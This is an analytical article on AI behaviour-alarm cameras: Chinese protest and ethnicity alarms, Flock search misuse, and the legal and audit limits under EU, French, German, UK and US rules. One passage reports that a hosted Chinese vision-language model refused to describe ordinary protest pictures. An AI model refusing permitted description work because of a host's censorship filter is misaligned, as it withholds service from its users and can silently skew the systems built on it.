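In China, camera makers have advertised alarms that detect protests. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports on a system from Dahua, one of the country's largest camera makers, that the US research company IPVM discovered. Dahua explained in a demonstration video that the system alerts police when a person holding a banner stays in view for a certain time. This is a loitering rule with an object added, so it needs a banner detector and a timer but no model of what is normal.

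Dahua launched its banner alarm in 2021 and still offered it in May 2023. The company deleted references to it after IPVM asked for comment, and did not reply to Radio Free Asia. It is not known which police forces, if any, use the alarm. Charles Rollet of IPVM sees no reason to track banners automatically except to track protests. The demonstration of the system mentions a person holding the banner and an alarm to police, which fits protests better than illegal advertising, another possible target.

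Other alarms concern who people are. IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* describes a programmers' guide for Dahua's residential security platform. IPVM also verified that a police platform from Hikvision, another large Chinese manufacturer, has alarms for protesters, religion and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China suppresses. Maye and Rollet's *Dahua Race and Skin Color Analytic Cameras* identifies four camera models whose specifications included "race" and "skin color".

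Newspapers took up several of IPVM's findings. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) recounts a December 2020 Washington Post report on Huawei's efforts to develop face-scanning software that could set off a "Uyghur alarm". A European executive resigned from Huawei soon after the report. According to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times found that Dahua's systems sent police real-time warnings about Uyghurs.

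An ethnicity alarm responds to a person's presence rather than to an unusual event, but it can use the same techniques as a contextual system. A program that recognises wheelchairs so it can score their users fairly has the same structure as one that recognises an ethnic group so it can apply stricter rules to that group.

Dahua had earlier denied selling an ethnicity-focused recognition function. In *Statement on Recent Media Reports* (2023), Dahua's British and Irish branch went further, saying the company had never sold any product "designed to target a specific racial or ethnic group" and never would. The statement does not mention protest, and its denial is hard to reconcile with the guide and the camera specifications unless the company means that its software only labels people and the buyer does the targeting.

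Chinese police are still buying such equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) examined government and corporate records from Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment and were acquiring biometric systems that use AI. Hikvision and Uniview remained major manufacturers despite US sanctions. However, purchase records can't show which alarms the police switch on.

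Tender documents show that police in Shanghai's Songjiang district wanted automatic alerts about 26 categories of people, including foreign journalists, university staff and families with abnormal electricity use, according to Radio Free Asia. Geoffrey Cain, who has written a book on Chinese surveillance, objects that such systems work backwards from behaviour that may be only vaguely connected to what the authorities want to stop. Because almost any habit is unusual somewhere, authorities can easily use statistical anomalies in this way.

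### Typed alarms and built-in norms

Dahua now sells a more flexible product, "Text-Defined Alarms", which lets users create an alarm by describing what should trigger it, according to its *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future*. Dahua's *What are Multimodal Models?* says that a custom alarm previously required training a network on thousands of labelled examples. The trade publication asmag lists other suppliers with similar products and gives the harmless example of an alert for a car that stops in a loading zone for more than five minutes.

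This also makes misuse harder for outsiders to find. The banner alarm was a product with a web page and a demonstration video, which is how IPVM learned of it. If a police officer types "person holding a banner" into a general system, there may be no public trace. Typed alarms may work badly, as tests of systems that ignored the definitions they were given showed, but this protects people little when officers can check each picture themselves.

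Norms can also come from the company that hosts a model. For *The party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) asked vision-language models to describe pictures. A control group of pictures mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations. Qwen, a Chinese model, answered 85 per cent of the prompts with these pictures when Alibaba hosted it, and all of them through a US host. ASPI concludes that Alibaba's filter may treat protest itself as sensitive.

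The test measured refusals, not alarms, and each control group had only 10 to 20 pictures. Still, an owner who uses such a service to describe footage should find out how the surveillance system scores a refusal. If the system treats a missing description as abnormal, it will raise an alarm whenever the service's censorship filter blocks the description of a protest, even though nobody set it up to detect protests.

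### From one purpose to another

Police use of Flock cameras has spread from local crime to immigration enforcement, according to search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. 404 Media reported in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* that the logs contain more than 4,000 searches that local and state police ran for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock and obtained the data by asking local police.

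Illinois then investigated. Its secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, counted 262 immigration-related searches in the town of Mount Prospect between mid-January and April 2025 (Shaw Local, 2026). A later audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois camera data in breach of state law, and Giannoulias ordered the company to shut off that access. The searches required only a new reason, not new cameras or changes to alarms.

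Some searches appear to have had no public purpose. The Institute for Justice (2026), a US legal advocacy group, lists a Florida deputy arrested for allegedly searching Flock 300 times for a woman the deputy wanted to date. An Ohio officer was suspended over hundreds of searches for a single number plate. These cases involve known targets, so they show the risks of stored footage more than the risks of behaviour alarms, but an anomaly system that keeps searchable tracks of everyone could be misused in the same way.

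Police in Hong Kong added facial recognition to the SmartView camera network in November 2026, two years after its launch, according to Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The network has more than 10,000 cameras, and the police plan to have 60,000 by 2028 and to connect it to cameras in shopping malls. They say the network is for both fighting crime and protecting national security. Whether its purpose has changed since 2024 depends on what officials promised then.

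France's debate about extending its Olympic trial is different because parliament could examine an evaluation before deciding. A change of purpose is easier to defend when the people affected can learn of it and object before it happens.

### Does monitoring change lawful conduct?

Protesters in the US have good reason to think police may search for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million Flock searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38. In Tempe, Arizona, officers looking for someone linked to a "No Kings" protest against the government apparently searched for any red vehicle within a certain period.

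Some of these searches protected protesters. A police officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that somebody planned to cause harm during protests. Searches labelled as protest-related made up fewer than one in 12,000, if "hundreds" means under 1,000. The true share could be higher, because about 20 per cent of the searches EFF reviewed gave vague reasons such as "investigation".

EFF says that tracking "undeniably creates a chilling effect" on animal rights activists, which discourages them from organising and demonstrating. The logs can't establish this, because they record police searches, not people who stayed at home. EFF also advises protesters to consider walking, cycling or parking further away. Anyone who follows this advice has changed their lawful behaviour, but the advice isn't evidence of how many people do.

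Researchers could directly test whether camera monitoring deters attendance by randomly assigning people on a mailing list to invitations that do or don't mention it, then counting who attends. If mentioning monitoring cut attendance from 10 to 8 per cent, they would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Asking people whether they would attend is cheaper, but intentions are a poor substitute for attendance. The experiment would measure the effect of a warning, which could be larger or smaller than that of a camera people barely notice.

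Lingering is easier to observe. Fereydouni and colleagues used the cameras themselves to record dwell times at the public market, so their data can't show how long people stayed before the cameras were installed. Observers could count stays by hand before and after installation, both at the site and at a similar square without alarms. Berlin could do this at Alexanderplatz and Görlitzer Park if counting starts before the planned cameras begin operating. The observers would also need to note who had left, since a total wouldn't distinguish a drop in drug dealers from a drop in teenagers talking on a bench.

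### The arguments of supporters and critics

Police and transport operators argue that alarms bring help sooner and spare staff from watching screens. The best support for the first claim is RATP's report that it halved its response time after an alert. Whether alarms spare staff depends on the alarm threshold, as the system at the Cannes film festival showed by raising too many.

Flock's presenter also told police in a webinar that video lets them follow a demonstration without officers on the ground "making it worse", 404 Media reports. That is plausible, since a line of police can provoke a crowd, but the presenter gave no measurements. Remote monitoring also makes it harder for protesters to know that police are watching. In the same webinar, police described using cameras and plate readers to reconstruct the movements of the attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025.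 This is a strong case for searching recorded footage after a serious crime, but it is not evidence for alarms about unusual behaviour.

Supporters also say that software which analyses movement or vehicles does not identify or track people. In Johnson City, Tennessee, a deputy police chief said the city's Flock cameras only photographed cars and plates and did not track people's movements, according to News From The States. Police elsewhere have searched Flock cameras for people by their clothes and tattoos. Cities can buy different Flock products, so the deputy chief may be right, but residents need an assurance about the functions installed in their own city. A separate set of cameras in Johnson City watches parks and schools for crimes and "suspicious individuals".

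Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights organisation, told Biddle that companies sell such technology with dramatic rescue stories, while police often use it for petty offences. The loitering searches confirm that petty uses occur, but not that they are common, because the Plano figure does not include the total number of searches.

Stanley also argues that only the company and the police enforce the safeguards on Flock's network. The Illinois audit is a counterexample, because a state official found the breach and stopped it. But it supports Stanley's point that outsiders have to check how the network is used. In the Florida case, too, reporters noticed the pattern in the department's audit data before the arrest.

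### Which technical limits hold

Most technical limits stop one kind of misuse and leave another open.

| Limit | What it hinders | How someone can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of events | New alarms for lawful conduct | The supplier adds typed alarms in an update |
| Two people must approve each rule | One person acting alone | Both follow the same order |
| Log of rule changes | Secret changes | Nobody reads it, or the owner edits it |
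| Skeletons instead of pictures | Recognition by face | The owner runs face recognition on the original video |
| Early deletion of footage | Searches of the distant past | The owner keeps alerts or face data for longer |
| No access for outside agencies | Direct searches by them | Local officers search on their behalf |

Police in Hong Kong say that they keep footage for up to 31 days but facial recognition data for up to 180 days, so the data can remain after the video is deleted. They also promise that a supervisor will approve each use of facial recognition, that they will log every operation and that a person will review the results. These controls can stop an officer from searching for a former partner, but they are much weaker against misuse that the supervisor wants.

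A fixed list works only if it excludes vague events. EFF reported that Flock would require officers to select a specific crime, and warned that this could also disguise dubious searches. The menu that Biddle later described included loitering as an official category. In August 2026, Flock tried again to curb misuse (Bonk, 2026, *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse*). The Norcross search took place in January, so it doesn't show whether those changes work.

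What a search log reveals depends on what officers write in it and who can read it. Police in Sacramento, California, used an ethnic slur for Roma people in six searches covering 12,885 plate readers. When EFF asked about the searches, the department said it had reminded staff to be careful about how they document their work. Careful wording alone would make the log less offensive without changing whom officers search for. After some police departments accidentally released the plates of millions of people, Flock reduced what the public can obtain through records requests, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Hiding the plates protects those people, but also hiding the reasons for searches would remove the information reporters used to find the loitering cases.

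An owner can make a log hard to alter by linking its entries. Each entry gets a short code

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a function that turns text into a code and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its code and all the later ones. An owner who holds the only copy could simply recalculate the whole chain, so an outside body has to receive the latest code regularly.

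Alarm systems also need a different log from search systems. A Flock search leaves an entry each time an officer runs one, whereas creating a behaviour rule leaves one entry and the rule then runs for months. The log should therefore record who wrote the rule, its exact wording, the cameras and hours it covers, and every alarm it raises. It should also record changes to the reference footage, the threshold and the calendar, because any of them can change what counts as abnormal without a change to a written rule.

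An outside reviewer can test the system with a set of clips that must not trigger an alarm, such as a person holding a sign, a group talking on a bench at night, and somebody handing out leaflets. The reviewer replays the clips after every change to the system and asks for an explanation whenever one triggers an alarm. The reviewer should keep the clips secret from the system's owner, who could otherwise exempt them and still flag everyone else for the same behavior.

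## Legal limits and outside checks

An owner who controls a system can usually switch off its technical limits, so the law and outside inspectors have to prevent misuse that those limits don't. Anyone planning a system has to establish, in this order, whether a law permits the analysis as well as the filming, whether the purpose is fixed, whether the software processes biometric data, what the owner must assess beforehand, and who can inspect the system afterwards.

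The law may allow public authorities to film a street without allowing them to use software to analyse people's behaviour. In 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took the view that existing French law did not let public authorities use behaviour-analysing cameras to detect offences, although thousands of ordinary street cameras were operating legally.

### Behaviour alarms under the EU's AI Act

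The AI Act heavily restricts face recognition, but its strictest rules don't cover most behaviour alarms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk list for law enforcement excludes software that detects "unusual behaviour or movements, such as running, raised arms" or a fighting stance, as long as the system doesn't identify anyone. The Commission also places video analysis that predicts overcrowding outside the category for assessing who may become a victim of crime.

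| What the system does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Flags running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone | Not on the high-risk list for police |
| Detects weapons or suspicious parcels | Not on the high-risk list for police |
| Infers anger or nervousness from posture | High-risk; banned at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |
| Evaluates how employees behave at work | High-risk |
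| Builds a profile of a person for a criminal investigation | High-risk |
| Compares faces or gaits with a stored database | High-risk; live police use in public places banned with narrow exceptions |
| Infers race or religion from a face or body | Banned, apart from some labelling of lawfully acquired data |

It is less clear what counts as biometric data. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act doesn't require this, and its definition covers behavioural characteristics such as the way someone walks. A skeleton of joints could therefore count as biometric data under the Act even if nobody can identify the person from it. The draft guidelines exclude weapon detection from biometrics in the high-risk list, but contain no similar statement about detecting unusual behaviour.

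Processing biometric data makes a system high-risk only if the system also identifies people remotely, sorts them by protected characteristics or infers their emotions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so the wording of alarms matters. A detector that reports "about to attack" may be inferring an intention from the body, whereas reporting a punch only describes a movement.

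The supplier's stated purpose determines the category, even if an operator checks each alarm. A supplier also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts, because the European Commission treats components that work together as one system. If a behaviour alarm passes its clip to a face recognition program, the classification has to cover both.

Typed alarms make a system's stated purpose a less reliable guide to its use. An owner who turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must then hand over technical documents and explain known faults, according to the official text of the Act's 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The supplier does not have this duty if it clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk, so a buyer should check the contract for such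 a clause.

Under the Act, an alarm advertised in China that infers ethnicity from a face would be illegal in the EU. A banner alarm, also advertised there, relies on object detection, so by the draft's reasoning it probably isn't even high-risk. Protesters would have to rely on data protection law, national police law and their fundamental rights instead.

The guidelines are not binding, and their wording may change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software supplier's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

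### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirmed the delay that trade publications had described. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on live police face recognition and on inferring race |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, which include biometrics and law enforcement |
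| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Suppose a police force and a shopping centre both start using high-risk systems in November 2027. If the police system was built for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. The shopping centre's system must comply only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether regular retraining to correct for drift would count as such a change, so the contract should specify who decides and who pays.

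Owners of behaviour alarms outside the high-risk list must still take measures to help their operators understand AI, although the amended Act doesn't require any specific level of knowledge. The GDPR or the separate EU rules for police data also apply whenever people in the footage are identifiable.

### France's closed list

France's Olympics law, *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), gave algorithmic video analysis a temporary legal basis. Article 10 allowed it only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. In *Médaille d'or de la surveillance, pour la France ?*, Artiguelong (2024) writes that the software could analyse footage from drones, public transport, and the venues and their surroundings, and calls the trial a high-risk experiment with personal data.

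A decree of August 2023 limited alerts to eight events:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- excessive crowd density
- a fire

The list does not include running or loitering. The law also requires the events to be predetermined, so a system that learns what is normal and flags anything else would not qualify. An owner could still make a listed event depend on context, for example by closing an area only at certain hours.

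Article 10 bans face recognition and any processing of biometric data in the trial. The software may not automatically link its results with other personal data, and an alert alone can't justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. A prefect, the state's local representative, has to authorise each use and specify the event, the area covered and a period of up to a month, which can be renewed.

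The Constitutional Council upheld these rules in May 2023 on the condition that prefects end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply. Five associations had opposed the article in a submission by OLN (2023), a French digital rights coalition. Revue Politique also objects to the procedure, because the CNIL had assessed a draft in which the trial ended on 31 December 2024, but the final law let it run until 31 March 2025.

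Parliament tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no link with the original bill. The decision concerned how parliament had passed the measure, so lawmakers could try again.

They did so in Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The government's bill would have ended the trial on 31 December 2027. The bill's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale argued that operators had had too little time to choose and adjust the software for 2024, and acknowledged that the proposed dates did not cover the 2030 Games. Allemand, Vicot and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Amendement N° CL3* to allow the trial only during the Games, but the amendment was rejected. LDH, a human rights league, warned senators in its note *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025) that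 the bill's security articles would seriously violate fundamental freedoms.

Negotiators from both chambers agreed on Article 35 in January 2026 and included ethical support for the staff involved, according to the Sénat (2026). The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026) records the final adoption of the bill on 5 February. Parliament thus extended a trial rather than creating a permanent power. A town that wants to take part needs to check the promulgated law and the current decree for the final dates and conditions.

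Pressure to allow wider uses of video surveillance continues. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an investigation into software tested in Toulouse, quotes a speaker who says the technology is ready to find a person live from a photograph if the law ever allows it in terrorism or other extreme cases. The ban on face recognition is thus a legal barrier, which parliament could remove without anyone installing new cameras.

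### German state police laws

Germany's 16 states largely set their own police laws. Baden-Württemberg, where Mannheim lies, lets police analyse footage automatically only to recognise patterns of behaviour that suggest a crime. Berlin changed its police law in December 2025 to allow video surveillance of high-crime places, along with automated behaviour detection. Hesse had gone further a year earlier by also permitting live face recognition for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

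Baden-Württemberg's law limits the purpose of video analysis but doesn't list events, so developers and police have to decide which movements suggest a crime. A kick is a fairly clear sign of one, but standing in a doorway for 20 minutes is ambiguous, even though drug dealers do it.

A 2018 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court on automatic number plate checks may affect how courts judge these laws. The court held that a check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate it scans, even when there is no match. If judges apply the same reasoning to behaviour, a state will have to justify scoring everyone who crosses the square, not just those who trigger an alarm.

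### Britain and the United States

Britain has no specific law on behaviour alarms, but their owners must follow data protection law, and the regulator's guidance on video surveillance explains how. Police and local councils in England and Wales must also take account of a government code on surveillance cameras. Breaching the code is not an offence in itself, but courts can consider it.

Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, private camera owners who process personal data to detect or prevent crime no longer have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people filmed, although the processing must still be necessary. Public authorities can't use this legal basis for their official tasks. In December 2025 the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for police face recognition and asked whether it should also cover software that infers people's emotions or actions. If it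 did, behaviour alarms would fall under rules written for such software.

The United States has no general federal law on the subject, so local rules matter most. In Oakland, Seattle and some other cities, elected representatives must approve surveillance technology and a policy for its use. San Francisco relaxed its rules in 2024, when voters allowed police to try new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

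Constitutional limits mainly concern long-term tracking. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city, because police could reconstruct people's habits from the footage. An alarm from one camera reveals much less, but a network that stores everyone's tracks for weeks would raise a similar problem.

Local authorities can also end a contract. Vogel (2026), in *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat*, reports that more than 80 have cancelled, rejected or switched off automatic number plate readers. These cases show that councils can act without first proving that anyone broke a rule, but not how they would vote on behaviour alarms.

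### What a closed list leaves open

Suppose a city's law permits only the eight events on the French list but doesn't fix the place, the hour or the threshold. Every Saturday at 14:00, 300 people protest in a 200-square-metre area in front of the town hall. The operator can target them without adding an event, by setting the crowd-density alarm for that area and hour to go off just below 1.5 people per square metre.

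| Listed event | Original setting | New setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive density | 5 people per square metre | 1 person per square metre | An alarm at 200 people instead of 1,000 |
| Person in a closed area | A building site | The town hall steps | An alarm when a protester sits on the steps |
| Person in a closed area | 22:00 to 06:00 | Saturdays, 13:00 to 16:00 | Alarms start during the protest and stop at night |

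An inspector who checked only the event names would find nothing wrong. A high published accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the change either, because the alarms might all be correct.

French prefects partly close this gap by fixing the area and period of each authorisation, but in the Olympic trial staff set the zones and limits within that area. A stronger rule would put every zone, schedule and threshold in the authorisation and require fresh approval for any change that increases the number of people who can trigger an alarm. Operators could still make urgent changes, for example when a burst water main closes a street, but those changes would expire after a day.

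For a system that learns what is normal, the authorisation would also have to identify the reference footage and the calendar.

### Assessment before use

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. The owner must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and say how to reduce them. EU rules for police require a similar assessment when the risk is high.

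The claim that a behaviour alarm system "improves security" is too vague to test. A useful assessment gives the expected number of false alarms per day, the groups most likely to trigger them, and the reason better lighting or more staff wouldn't work as well. It should also set a result that would lead the owner to switch the system off, because otherwise the owner can describe almost any outcome as a reason to continue.

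The AI Act also requires public bodies and some other users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. Since July 2026 they have been allowed to reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This saves work, but an assessment of how an owner stores footage may be of little help in judging whether the alarms discourage protest. Most behaviour alarms don't require a fundamental rights assessment because they aren't high-risk.

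The 2026 amendments also make it easier to measure errors by group. Owners and suppliers may now use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or disability, to detect and correct bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments don't require these checks, so a buyer who wants them has to put them in the contract.

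*Balancing privacy and trust*, a Dublin City University article on traffic cameras, recommends giving residents a say in how a city uses the data, instead of only informing them afterwards. It also proposes citizen review boards and third-party audits. For behaviour alarms, a board could examine the alarms' zones and hours on a map, which takes no technical training.

### Published figures and access for inspectors

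Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Buyers receive those instructions, but the public may not. A single accuracy percentage also cannot show that few correct alerts needed a response, as was the case at RATP. For each event and site, an owner should publish the number of alarms, how many were correct, how many led to action and how many staged events the system missed. The owner should also publish the current zones, hours and thresholds with these figures, except where that would help someone avoid detection of a serious crime.

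An independent evaluator also needs access to the logs and the right to run unannounced tests. France's evaluation committee was independent of the operators but had to work with the statistics they had kept. A law can prevent this by specifying which records operators must keep before the trial begins and making continued use of the system depend on those records.

The amended AI Act lets equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents through the authority that supervises AI products. That authority must obtain the documents from the supplier or owner if necessary. But the bodies can request only documents that exist under the Act, and there may be few for a system outside the high-risk list. Data protection authorities have their own powers to inspect such a system if it processes personal data.

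### Spot audits for camera networks

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes adding an independent record-keeper and unannounced audits where streets have enough cameras to follow people continuously. In an early version of the proposal (Gunma University, 2024), the Japanese team would build the network and the recording scheme, and a team in Singapore would develop tracking, anomaly detection and detection of criminals' behaviour patterns.

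*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) explains the design that Fujii published in October 2026. A city runs its AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any result leaves the system, the operator declares which cameras it came from, the period it covers and its purpose. The Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules and enters the decision in a log that is hard to alter. It has no key to the footage and can't see the result, so it does not become a second organisation watching the street.

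This also means the Recorder can't verify that a declaration is true. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. Auditors therefore make unannounced checks, comparing declarations with what the operator released. An operator caught lying can face administrative penalties, prosecution and public disclosure.

Fujii doesn't propose one audit rate or penalty for every case. The expected cost of being caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. If auditors check a share a of all releases at random and always recognise a false declaration, a single misuse doesn't pay when

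a × penalty > benefit

With 1 per cent of releases audited, the penalty has to be worth more than 100 times the benefit. Repeated misuse is easier to catch. The chance of detecting at least one of n false declarations is

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If auditors check a random 1 per cent of releases, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 300 false declarations, the number of searches in the Florida case. Their chance of detecting a single false declaration, used to search for one journalist, is only 1 per cent. They could improve these odds by checking a larger share of releases that concern protests, places of worship or individuals.

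Fujii acknowledges other gaps. Someone who bypasses the firewall leaves no entry in the log, so detecting the bypass depends on ordinary computer security. The organisations that the Recorder oversees could gain influence over it. Fujii suggests giving the Recorder's role to a judicial institution, or to a body between the courts and the administration, with oversight by several parties. The scheme may also faithfully enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopts them.

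If an operator redraws a zone around the town hall steps and declares each resulting behaviour alarm as "person in a closed area", an audit will find the declarations true, even though the operator changed which area counts as closed. Each declaration should therefore identify the version of the zone, schedule, threshold and reference footage that produced the alarm. Auditors could then replay the clip with the approved settings and see whether it still triggers an alarm.

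The check must not delay urgent warnings either. If someone is on a railway track, the system could send the alarm immediately, and auditors could examine the declaration later.

### What is known about residents' acceptance

Fujii sets a demanding test for acceptance. People must say that they accept the monitoring because they have benefited from it or experienced no harm. They must also show no change in their routes, information searches, expression or attendance at assemblies. Someone who agrees only because they can't avoid the cameras is resigned and doesn't count as accepting them.

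No published trial appears to have met this test. In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents expressed positive opinions, but the experiment did not measure whether they changed their behaviour. Zorz points out that these results do not meet Fujii's own criteria.

The Japanese study *自治体でのAIカメラ利活用* (*Municipal use of AI cameras*) examined pilots that included behaviour detection. It found that poor communication with residents had caused no social problems in the pilots, but recommended better ways of informing residents before full-scale use. An absence of complaints is weak evidence of acceptance if some residents don't know what the cameras do.

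Attitudes also differ between countries. Wang and Yang, in *AI Eyes on the Road*, surveyed 720 people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras. Respondents in all three regions preferred conventional cameras to those with AI, and liked AI combined with public shaming least. Chinese respondents accepted the AI versions significantly more than European and American respondents did. A city therefore shouldn't rely on a survey from another country. Opinions about catching speeding drivers also may not carry over to alarms about people sitting on a bench.

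Fujii would use anonymous surveys to measure changes in behaviour and expects few people to stay away if a city properly controls how it uses the information. Unlike cameras, surveys can reach people who have stopped visiting a square. But people may misremember their habits or not notice a change in them, so surveys can't replace hand counts at the site.
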